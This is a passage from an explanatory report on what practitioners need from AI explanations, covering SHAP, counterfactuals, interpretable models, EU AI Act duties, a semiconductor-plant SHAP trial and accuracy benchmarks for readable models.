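# What practitioners need from AI explanations in industry, finance and public administration

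## What an AI explanation is and who asks for one

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods meant to let people understand why an AI system gave an output. Older industrial software followed rules written by engineers, so people could trace a result back to the rule behind it. XAI is needed because most current systems instead use machine-learning models, which take their numerical settings from past data. A large model may have billions of these settings, and the people who built it can inspect every one and still be unable to say why it flagged a machine or turned down an applicant. Factories, utilities, banks and public bodies nevertheless use such models where someone has to act on the output, check it, or justify it to somebody else.

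### A pump with an alarm

In an invented example, an AI model estimates the risk that a pump moving water around a plant will soon fail. The model uses readings from two sensors on the pump, one for temperature and one for vibration. An alarm sounds when the estimated risk reaches 40%.

| Estimated failure risk | Normal vibration | High vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 10% | 20% |
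| High temperature | 30% | 60% |

One morning both readings are high, the estimate is 60% and the alarm sounds. The person on shift wants to know why, and there is more than one correct answer.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Here it divides 50 percentage points, the difference between this morning's 60% and the 10% of an ordinary day. High temperature alone adds 20 points and high vibration alone adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when both readings are high, because the two inputs interact, and it is not obvious which input should get them.

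The Shapley value is the best-known way of settling this. It comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. The method is to add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and to average what each one contributes when its turn comes. With two inputs there are two orders:

- Temperature first: the risk goes from 10% to 30%, so temperature contributes 20 points. Adding vibration then takes it from 30% to 60%, so vibration contributes 30.
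- Vibration first: the risk goes from 10% to 20%, so vibration contributes 10 points. Adding temperature then takes it from 20% to 60%, so temperature contributes 40.

Temperature's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30 points. Vibration's is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20 points. The two add up to the full rise of 50 points, as Shapley values always do. Each value equals what the input adds alone plus half of the extra 20 points that come from combining the two inputs.

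For a model with n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others stay at their baseline. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i; for the pump it is always one half. The number of sets doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs already has more than a million of them. For that reason practitioners rarely compute the values in full. SHAP, a family of software tools, usually estimates them.

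The choice of baseline tends to get less attention than it deserves. "Normal" was an easy choice for the pump, but an analyst could just as well ask why this pump is at 60% when another hot pump, with normal vibration, is at 30%. Against that baseline, vibration accounts for all 30 points of the difference and temperature for none, even though the model and the alarm are the same as before.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. With normal vibration, the risk would be 30%, which is below the threshold, so there would be no alarm. Normal temperature would also prevent the alarm, by lowering the risk to 20%. Unlike the attribution, this explanation takes the alarm threshold into account. However, it describes the model, and the pump only indirectly. If a faulty vibration sensor always read "normal", the alarm would stay silent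 while the bearing continued to wear out. The Shapley values have the same limit. The 30 points for temperature describe its contribution to the model's estimate, and heat may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

### Other kinds of explanation

LIME, another attribution tool, varies the inputs around one case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them, giving nearby cases more weight than distant ones. If the fit for the pump left out the most distant case, in which both readings are normal, it would give temperature 40 points and vibration 30. Those figures differ from the Shapley values, though neither pair is wrong, because the two methods define credit differently.

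A heatmap is a coloured overlay marking the regions of an image that most affected the output, such as the part of a weld photograph that led to a "defect" label. Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the current one, for instance five earlier pumps with similar readings and what happened to them.

All of these are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that people cannot read directly. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points-based scorecard, does not need one because it is simple enough for a person to read its decision logic. The pump model is also interpretable, since it consists only of the four percentages and the 40% threshold. In practice, SHAP would be unnecessary for it but could be useful for a monitor that combined two hundred sensor streams.

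It also matters whether an explanation covers one output or the whole model. Shapley values for this morning's alarm explain one output, while the table of four percentages explains the model. The table shows that high vibration adds 10 points on a cool pump and 30 on a hot one, a difference hidden by the attribution's average of 20. For large models, analysts often summarize the whole model by averaging attributions over thousands of cases, which ranks the inputs but tends to hide such interactions.

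Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. It is separate from whether a person understands the explanation or can act on it, which has to be tested with people. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers from nine computer-science conferences over five years, all of which tested explanations on human subjects. They sorted what the papers measured into four groups: trust, understanding, usability, and how well the person and the AI perform together. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. The review also cites an estimate that only about a fifth of projects evaluating explainable AI involve human subjects. Many of the user studies concern recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, which is a very different setting from running pumps or checking credit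 models.

### Who asks, and what they have to do next

Most people who ask for explanations are practitioners, which here means anyone who builds, checks or works with an AI system as part of their job.

The developer built the model and has to decide whether to release it, retrain it or leave it alone. Developers usually ask for an explanation because they suspect a problem. If an attribution assigns much of a prediction to an input with no physical link to wear, such as the sensor's serial number, the developer has probably found a flaw in the training data. Rong and colleagues class this use as detecting undesired behaviour. It requires a detailed explanation, which the developer has the time and training to work through.

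The operator has less time and a different need. When the alarm sounds, the operator can stop the pump, switch to a standby, send someone to look or let the pump run. "Temperature 30, vibration 20" is not enough to choose among these options. It might help more to know that a fitter replaced the vibration sensor yesterday, or that pumps in this state have generally lasted until the end of the shift. The operator must also judge whether to believe the alarm. An explanation that makes a false alarm look convincing leads to over-reliance, which is following an AI output when it is wrong.

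A week later, a process engineer reviews the same alarm along with 39 others. The engineer needs to prevent more of these alarms by changing something, perhaps the flow rate, the maintenance interval or the alarm threshold itself. That requires knowing the patterns across many alarms and something about their physical cause. The model can supply the patterns, but the engineer has to work out the cause from their own knowledge of pumps, using the model's output as a clue.

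Validators and auditors decide whether others may rely on a model they did not build. A validator normally works inside the organisation, for example in a bank's independent model-checking team, while an auditor often comes from outside. Either may approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions. An explanation of a single alarm is of little use to them because it covers only one case. They need to know how the model behaves across the range of inputs it will meet and how often it has been right, and they need enough documentation for someone else to repeat the check.

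Unlike all of these, the affected person is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision, such as a loan applicant or a benefit claimant. The pump example has no such person, but the same four percentages could be a lender's estimates of default, with high existing debt in place of high temperature and a recent missed payment in place of high vibration. If the lender refused anyone at 40% or above, a refused applicant could correct a wrong record, pay down the debt and apply again, complain, or give up. A counterfactual suits this person well as long as it names a change they can make. For example, if applicants who never missed a payment are told that the loan would have been approved without the missed payment, they know which record to correct.

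BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, bases its whole argument on that next step. It argues that without insight into a decision, consumers cannot judge whether it was justified, spot an error or discrimination, or challenge the result. BEUC campaigns for consumers and is arguing for a generous reading of the law, but its test of an explanation, whether the recipient can use it, also works for the other four roles.

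### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, turns some of these needs into legal duties. The duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, and the Act divides them between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for in-house use is both provider and deployer.

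A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the product-safety legislation in the Act's Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm DLA Piper summarises these uses as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Credit scoring comes under essential services. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

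The pump monitor could count as a safety component, depending on what happens if it fails. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component, and its recitals exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation. A monitor that only helps to schedule repairs would normally be excluded, but the amended Act still treats it as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

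Three articles deal with explanation. Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions covering, among other things, the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its technical means of producing information that helps explain an output. The words "where applicable" leave much open, and the article does not prescribe SHAP, an interpretable model or any other technique.

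Article 14, on human oversight, requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it while it is in use. This includes interpreting its output correctly, staying alert to over-reliance, and overriding or stopping the system. How closely people must supervise individual decisions is open to interpretation. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned from Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, interprets Article 14 as requiring general supervision but not a detailed examination of each decision.

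Article 86 gives affected people their own right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so a chart of Shapley values would seldom be enough by itself. According to the Austrian manual, the right applies even if a human made the final decision, provided the AI output was more than a minor factor. It does not apply where other EU law, chiefly data protection law, already provides such a right.

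Article 86 does not cover systems under point 2 of Annex III (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). That point concerns critical infrastructure, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If the pump were in a public waterworks and its monitor counted as a safety component, Articles 13 and 14 would protect the operator's ability to understand the monitor, but a household that lost its water could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

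The 2026 amendment also delayed parts of the Act, partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late. The delay, set out in the full text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, with separate arrangements for machinery.

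Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment does not change it or give it a new date. The amendment also kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so Article 86 began to apply then. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date.

The Article 86 right to an explanation may have little force before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies these systems clearly enough, and the amendment has no transitional rule for Article 86 that settles the question. Article 111(2) makes the claimant's case harder. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, the Act binds its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although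 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would let a bank keep a 2026 scoring model unchanged and owe no Article 86 explanation for it even in 2028, though data-protection law might still impose its own requirements.

### Four views of what people need

The law leaves the choice of method largely to providers and deployers, and people disagree about how to choose. Those who favour post-hoc explanation would use whichever model predicts failures or defaults most accurately and compute the reasons for its outputs afterwards. Advocates of interpretable models prefer a model that people can understand directly, because a separately computed explanation may misrepresent what the model did. Those who take a more user-centred approach first identify the question that the operator, validator or applicant needs answered, then choose the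 model and the explanation to suit it. Sceptics of explanation rely on testing before use and monitoring afterwards, because they consider a record of how often a model's outputs were right better evidence than an account of why it produced them.

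## First view: keep the accurate model and explain it afterwards

The case for post-hoc explanation starts with accuracy. A plant saves money when its model predicts failures and defects correctly. With thousands of sensor readings, the most accurate model is often one that nobody can read, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees. Explaining such a model afterwards can take little extra work. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), an ordinary office computer took about a second to compute SHAP values for 957 production batches with up to 3,614 inputs each.

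The same tool can also be used with many models. SHAP and LIME are model-agnostic, meaning they can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone, although faster versions of SHAP use the model's structure. A factory might run one model for bearings and another for furnaces and replace both within two years, while its engineers keep reading the same kind of chart.

Explanations may help production-line workers. In a Siemens factory experiment described in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), inspectors who saw explanations made fewer errors than those who saw only the AI's assessment. Process engineers have the more ambitious hope of discovering relationships that nobody at the plant knows about. A model fitted to years of production records may have picked up such a relationship, and engineers can use attributions to work out where to look for it.

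### What the surveys cover

Researchers have published a good deal on these methods in manufacturing. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviews 102 papers on predictive maintenance, the use of data to predict when equipment will need attention. The papers were selected from 6,932 results of a search of four databases in June 2023. Anomaly detection, which identifies only whether something is wrong, was the most common task, followed by fault diagnosis and the prediction of remaining life in roughly equal numbers. Although SHAP was by far the most used method, post-hoc explanations were only slightly more common than interpretable models. Papers on fault diagnosis used interpretable models more often.

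*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Additive Manufacturing* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies of industrial 3D printing. SHAP is again the most common method, used in 22 studies, compared with six for LIME. But the tasks are different. Fifteen studies deal with quality control and 11 with choosing process settings such as layer height, because a printing engineer usually wants to know how to make the next part better.

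The two surveys differ on which models count as interpretable and which as explained, so their totals are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues count random forests and boosted trees as interpretable by design. Both methods combine many decision trees, often hundreds. A person can read any one of the trees, but nobody can follow how all of them together produce a prediction. The semiconductor study described below used boosted trees and needed SHAP to explain them.

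Evidence about users is thin. Cummins and colleagues excluded 34 papers at screening because they mentioned an explanation method without showing anything it had produced. In the remaining papers, many explanations had no intended audience except, implicitly, the model's designer. But one team asked domain experts about fault trees for domestic heaters and got a favourable response, and another tested a vehicle-fault model on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose online crowd workers are not necessarily mechanics. Many of the papers also used public datasets, such as bearing tests and simulated jet engines, so they had no maintenance crew to ask.

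Nguyen and colleagues found that eight of their 38 studies (21%) evaluated explanations quantitatively. A study could be among the eight because it calculated how stable its SHAP values were, without showing them to anyone. The 21% is therefore a different measure from the estimate cited by Rong and colleagues that about a fifth of evaluations involve human subjects. Only two of the 38 studies used human-centred design.

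The surveys also disagree about how mature the field is. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI for 3D printing is technically ready for industrial use, mainly because the underlying models predict well. Yet they report little evidence on how the models perform on other machines or when a process drifts, and they cite Moosavi, Farajzadeh-Zanjani and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, as finding that most work is still at the proof-of-concept stage. Puthanveettil Madathil (2024), in *Towards next gen smart manufacturing systems*, blames inconsistent adoption partly on the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a review of 63 articles, emphasizes fitting explanations to maintenance workflows.

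Rosário and Dias (2025), in *Illuminating Industry Evolution*, are more optimistic and see growing maturity in 98 publications. Their count is weak evidence about factories, because they searched for industry and decision-making in general and give two different versions of the search. The cautious surveys are more convincing, because a model's accuracy is no evidence that its explanations help anyone, and rising publication numbers mostly reflect researchers' interest.

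### A trial in a semiconductor plant

The study by Senoner and colleagues is unusual because it changed production. They worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, a maker of high-power semiconductors, at its plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland. A silicon wafer there goes through 200 processes before the plant cuts it into 62 transistor chips and tests each one. The plant learns the yield, the share of chips that pass, only at the end, so it cannot tell from a bad batch which process spoiled it.

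The company supplied records of 1,197 batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch. To keep the real yields confidential, it rescaled them so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1. Only one measurement had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25, so a conventional search for correlations would have found little.

The researchers trained a boosted-tree model on 957 batches and held back 240 for testing. On the held-back batches, its yield predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the best linear models. They calculated a SHAP value for every measurement in every training batch. Each value shows how many points that measurement raised or lowered the predicted yield, relative to the average prediction.

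To decide which processes to improve, they combined these values into a score for each process:

Θₖ = Σⱼ (1/M) Σᵢ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|

Here φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the SHAP value of measurement j in batch i, M is the number of batches, and the outer sum covers all measurements taken in process k. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a measurement that raises yield in some batches and lowers it in others still counts as important. The score was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes. The two highest scores were 4.18 for process 25, which implants impurities into the silicon, and 2.30 for process 166, an etching step.

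The researchers next had to decide what to change. Nobody could set the measurements in these two processes directly, but the plant's engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine had done the work. The researchers therefore averaged the SHAP values by machine, this time keeping the minus signs. In implantation, machine QI615 averaged +2.4 points, while the other two averaged −13.4 and −11.4. In etching, QP212 was best at +1.6 and QP233 worst at −13.5. The researchers proposed sending wafers to QI615 and QP212.

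Hitachi ABB tested this on a new batch of 24 wafers. It split them into four groups of six and treated them identically except in the two processes:

| Group | Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 |
| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 |

The 47.8-point gap between groups 1 and 4 is larger than the plant could expect in normal production, because the trial compared the worst machines with the best. The study's more modest headline figure is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss for group 4, compared with the average in past records. If 10% of chips had failed before, about 7.8% would fail afterwards. The trial used a single batch, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it.

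After seeing the results, the plant's experts could suggest physical reasons. The two poor implantation machines were prone to particles that ruin chips, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers.

Hitachi ABB then used the method on a different chip whose low yield it had not been able to explain. The model linked the low yield to two etching processes that the company's usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had missed. Engineers changed both, and yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at the plant could have contributed.

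The researchers also checked what simpler methods would have found. On the first chip, a linear model picked out one measurement from implantation and none from etching, although etching made the larger difference in the trial. A single decision tree, which a person could read, did better. Its average error of 6.7 points was not significantly worse than the boosted trees' 6.2, but it did not identify QP233, the machine that scored badly in the trial, as a problem. The comparison did not include a table of average yield by machine, which might have identified the same machines without AI.

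A second case from chip-making combines post-hoc and interpretable methods. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), written by the developers of the software toolkit it covers, describes engineers who wanted a decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. The developers used an accurate neural network to help train a small tree, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree's main inputs included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The engineers controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The account mentions no control group.

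### Attribution and cause

The most serious objection is that an attribution describes the model, not necessarily the causes an engineer needs to find to repair a machine. Production records contain many coincidences. If a plant had happened to send its best wafers to QI615, the model would have learned to associate QI615 with high yield, and SHAP would have accurately attributed the model's high predictions to that machine. Moving more wafers to it would not have raised yield. Senoner and colleagues accept that their method rests on correlations. They also cite work showing that someone can deliberately build a model for which post-hoc methods give misleading explanations.

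They reply that an attribution should be treated as a suggestion. Engineers look for a physical mechanism that would fit it, then run a trial to see whether the change works. At Hitachi ABB, the wafers in all four groups came from the same batch and differed only in the machines used, so better wafers could not explain the result.

A trial of this kind can show that a change works, but not necessarily that the attribution behind it was accurate. The average SHAP values suggested that moving from the worst machine to the best would gain about 16 points in implantation and 15 in etching. In the trial, the implantation change alone gained 12.4 points and the etching change alone 47.5. With the etching change already made, the implantation change added only 0.3. The attributions had identified good machines but were a poor guide to how much each change would gain or which to make first. Senoner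 and colleagues point out that the process score also reflects how often the plant had used the bad machines. This makes it more useful for explaining past losses than for predicting what a particular batch would gain. The trial also could not show whether any of the 159 low-scoring processes deserved attention, because the plant did not change them.

Trials are also expensive. Hitachi ABB was running close to capacity and agreed to test only two changes. A power company can test even less, because it cannot let transformers fail to find out whether an explanation was right. It can make weaker checks, such as opening a part after removing it. In a study of gas compressors described by Cummins and colleagues, researchers compared the inputs SHAP highlighted with the written reports on each fault. Agreement with a report makes an attribution more believable, but the report may be wrong about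 the cause.

### Sensors that measure the same thing

Nguyen and colleagues list correlated inputs among the known weaknesses of SHAP and LIME. A simplified version of the pump from the introduction shows why. Suppose the model starts from a 10% risk of failure and adds 20 points for high temperature and 30 for high vibration. When both are high, the estimate is 60%, and vibration gets more of the credit.

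The plant now fits a second vibration sensor next to the first, and the two always agree. When the developers retrain the model, it might average the two sensors or ignore one of them. Measured against an ordinary day, the Shapley values would be:

| Model | Temperature | Vibration A | Vibration B | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vibration sensor | 20 | 30 | none fitted | 60% |
| Two sensors, averaged | 20 | 15 | 15 | 60% |
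| Two sensors, B ignored | 20 | 30 | 0 | 60% |

In the middle row, temperature has become the most important input, although neither the pump nor the estimate has changed. An engineer working down the list would start with the cooling system.

The version of SHAP matters too. Some versions, including the one Senoner and colleagues define, estimate missing readings from the known ones, so they can credit a sensor that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses sensor A but not sensor B, and a high reading on B implies a high reading on A. If the calculation adds B first, the high reading on B raises the estimate by 30 points and A adds nothing afterwards. If it adds A first, A adds the 30 points and B adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, so each sensor gets 15 points.

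The usual remedy is to group sensors that measure the same thing and add up their shares. Vibration then gets 30 points in every row of the table. Senoner and colleagues did something similar when they scored whole processes, and six of their ten highest-ranked measurements came from the implantation process. They also note that a common alternative, removing one sensor at a time and checking the accuracy, handles duplicates worse. When one vibration sensor is removed, the model can still use the other, so both appear useless.

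Grouping works only if somebody knows which sensors belong together. Two measurements from different processes can also move together, and a score for each process would still split the credit between them. Removing the minus signs before adding distorts the scores further. If one measurement raises the estimate by 40 points and another from the same process lowers it by 10, the process scores 50 even though its net effect is 30. Practitioners can check a ranking by training a different kind of model and comparing the two rankings. When Senoner and colleagues replaced their boosted trees with a random forest, the two rankings of processes had a correlation of 0.93 and led to the same choice of machines.

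### The choice of baseline

*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) criticizes Shapley values in chip-making for depending on an arbitrary baseline and ignoring the order of the production steps. A wafer goes through its steps in sequence, and damage at an early step can affect everything that follows, but the Shapley calculation includes orders in which the last step comes first.

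The baseline at Hitachi ABB was the average predicted yield, so the SHAP values depended on how the plant had been using its machines. QI615 averaged +2.4 points and QI613 averaged −13.4, a difference of 15.8. If another plant had only these two machines, used them equally often and saw the same difference between them, the figures would be about +7.9 and −7.9. QI615 would look three times as beneficial even though the machine itself was no better.

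Defenders of SHAP can reply that a baseline is not arbitrary once someone has decided what to compare. Senoner and colleagues wanted to know why some batches did worse than others, and the average batch is a sensible reference for that. A trial avoids the problem by comparing one machine directly with another. It also preserves the order of production, since the wafers pass through the real steps in sequence.

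Comparing against an average baseline can't reveal a fault that never varies. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. The error affects every batch equally, so the model has no better batches to learn from and the explanation attributes none of the defects to temperature. Engineers would have to change the temperature for some batches and compare the results.

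## Second view: use models that people can read

An engineer who uses SHAP has to check both the model and the attributions computed from it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should build interpretable models instead wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm. She argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model, which can be wrong about the first, and that a black box, meaning a model nobody can read, is often no more accurate than an interpretable one.

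One objection to explaining a black box is that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. If an explanation reproduced the model perfectly, an organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different inputs. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Race could therefore improve a linear approximation even if COMPAS never used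 it.

Rudin criticizes COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge could see that omission if the formula were readable. According to Rudin, a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does, but a company would struggle to sell it.

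The claim that explanations must be wrong fits some methods better than others. It fits LIME, which imitates the model with a simpler formula. But the statement "with normal vibration, the risk would be 30%" is exactly true of the pump model, although it leaves out most of the model. Shapley values are also exact when computed in full. The weakness of both is what they omit, and Rudin would call many such outputs summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

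### Formulas, scorecards and rule lists

The pump model from the introduction shows what an attribution can omit. One formula produces all four of its percentages:

risk = 10 + 20T + 10V + 20TV

T is 1 when temperature is high and 0 when it is normal, and V does the same for vibration. The last term adds 20 points only when both are high, so anyone who reads the formula can see the interaction. The Shapley values of 30 and 20 don't show it, because each includes half of those points. An operator who took "temperature 30" to mean that heat always adds 30 points would expect a hot pump with normal vibration to reach 40% and set off the alarm, but the model puts that pump at 30%, which is too low to set it off.

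The same model can take other readable forms. A rule list is a series of if–then statements in a fixed order. Here, if both readings are high, the risk is 60%; otherwise, if temperature is high, it is 30%; otherwise, if vibration is high, it is 20%; otherwise, it is 10%. A scorecard gives points for each condition and converts the total into a risk. With two points for high temperature and one for high vibration, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Operators can add the points in their heads, and a lender with a similar scorecard can see which conditions lowered a refused applicant's score.

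Both forms become clumsy when there are many continuous readings, because someone has to decide where "high" begins. A generalized additive model gives each reading its own curve instead:

g(expected outcome) = β + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β is a starting value, and the curve fⱼ shows how much the total rises or falls as input j changes. The basic version has only these terms, but many newer versions add terms fⱼₖ, each for the interaction between two inputs. The function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. For the pump, g changes nothing, β is 10, the two curves are 20T and 10V, and the pair term is 20TV. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is often the logarithm of the odds, so the contributions add up in log-odds rather than percentage points.

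The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees, much like the boosted trees in the semiconductor study. But each tree can use only one input, or two for a pair term, so a set of charts can show the whole model.

People still have to read the charts, and a model that monitors 200 sensors would have 200 curves and 19,900 possible pairs, although the software normally selects only a few pairs. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms EBMs learn are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricted each pair term to a simple bell-like shape and, on six datasets, came close to the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted pair terms. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that estimating the uncertainty in an EBM's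 curves normally takes heavy computation, and that without such an estimate a reader cannot easily tell which inputs matter.

Readable models are no better than others at finding causes. An additive model trained on the semiconductor plant's records could have picked up the same coincidences as the boosted trees, so engineers would still have needed a trial.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

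Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables whose columns mean something to a person. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again, and its most accurate predictors were models with few inputs.

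*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) similarly found no strict trade-off when it compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. Since then, tabular foundation models have raised the level of predictive performance that readable models need to match. These are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. They use the labelled rows of a new table as examples and predict further rows without being retrained.

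Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared all these types on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and EBM are readable, unlike CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and TabICLv2, a foundation model.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
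|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

EBM was never more than two points behind CatBoost, but it trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression was another 4.1 to 7.6 points behind EBM, so the choice of readable model mattered more than the choice between EBM and boosted trees. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a larger gap between readable models on one of its seven datasets, where logistic regression scored 0.358 and a single decision tree 0.932 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The boosted-tree method XGBoost scored 0.974.

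The gaps were wider when the models predicted numbers. On 119 datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured error relative to the spread of the values and got 0.601 for EBM, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2.

EBM does less well on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on pairwise contests, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. In the leaderboard of 99 methods printed in *TabAbax* (2026), the best EBM version scores 1,254, slightly above XGBoost with default settings (1,209). It scores below the best version of LightGBM, another boosted-tree method (1,411), and far below the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular (1,957). These ratings imply that EBM would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%.

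Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 20.6% lower than EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's. The gap for EBM was 14.4% when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, and the most likely reason it grew is that competing methods improved.

Additive models do better on some problems. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. EBM had an average rank of 2.26, behind the foundation model TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. The researchers had used TabPFN, a black box, to find which interactions the readable EBM should include.

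Additive models may also lose less accuracy when conditions change, such as when a factory's process drifts. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a region of the data from training and tested models on that region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², the share of variation a model explains, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was 0.12. The researchers started with 40 datasets and left out those that could not separate the models, such as ones where both failed, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

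Rudin objects to benchmarks like these because they keep the dataset fixed, whereas a practitioner who can read a model can find faults in the data and retrain it. That is an advantage, but the practitioner could also train a black box on the corrected data. On current evidence, a good additive model is often nearly as accurate as boosted trees and usually less accurate than the best foundation models. An organisation can measure the difference on its own data before deciding. A difference of two percentage points would mean 2,000 more errors for a lender with 100,000 applications, and perhaps one more a year for a plant with 50 alarms.

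### Images, sensor signals and text

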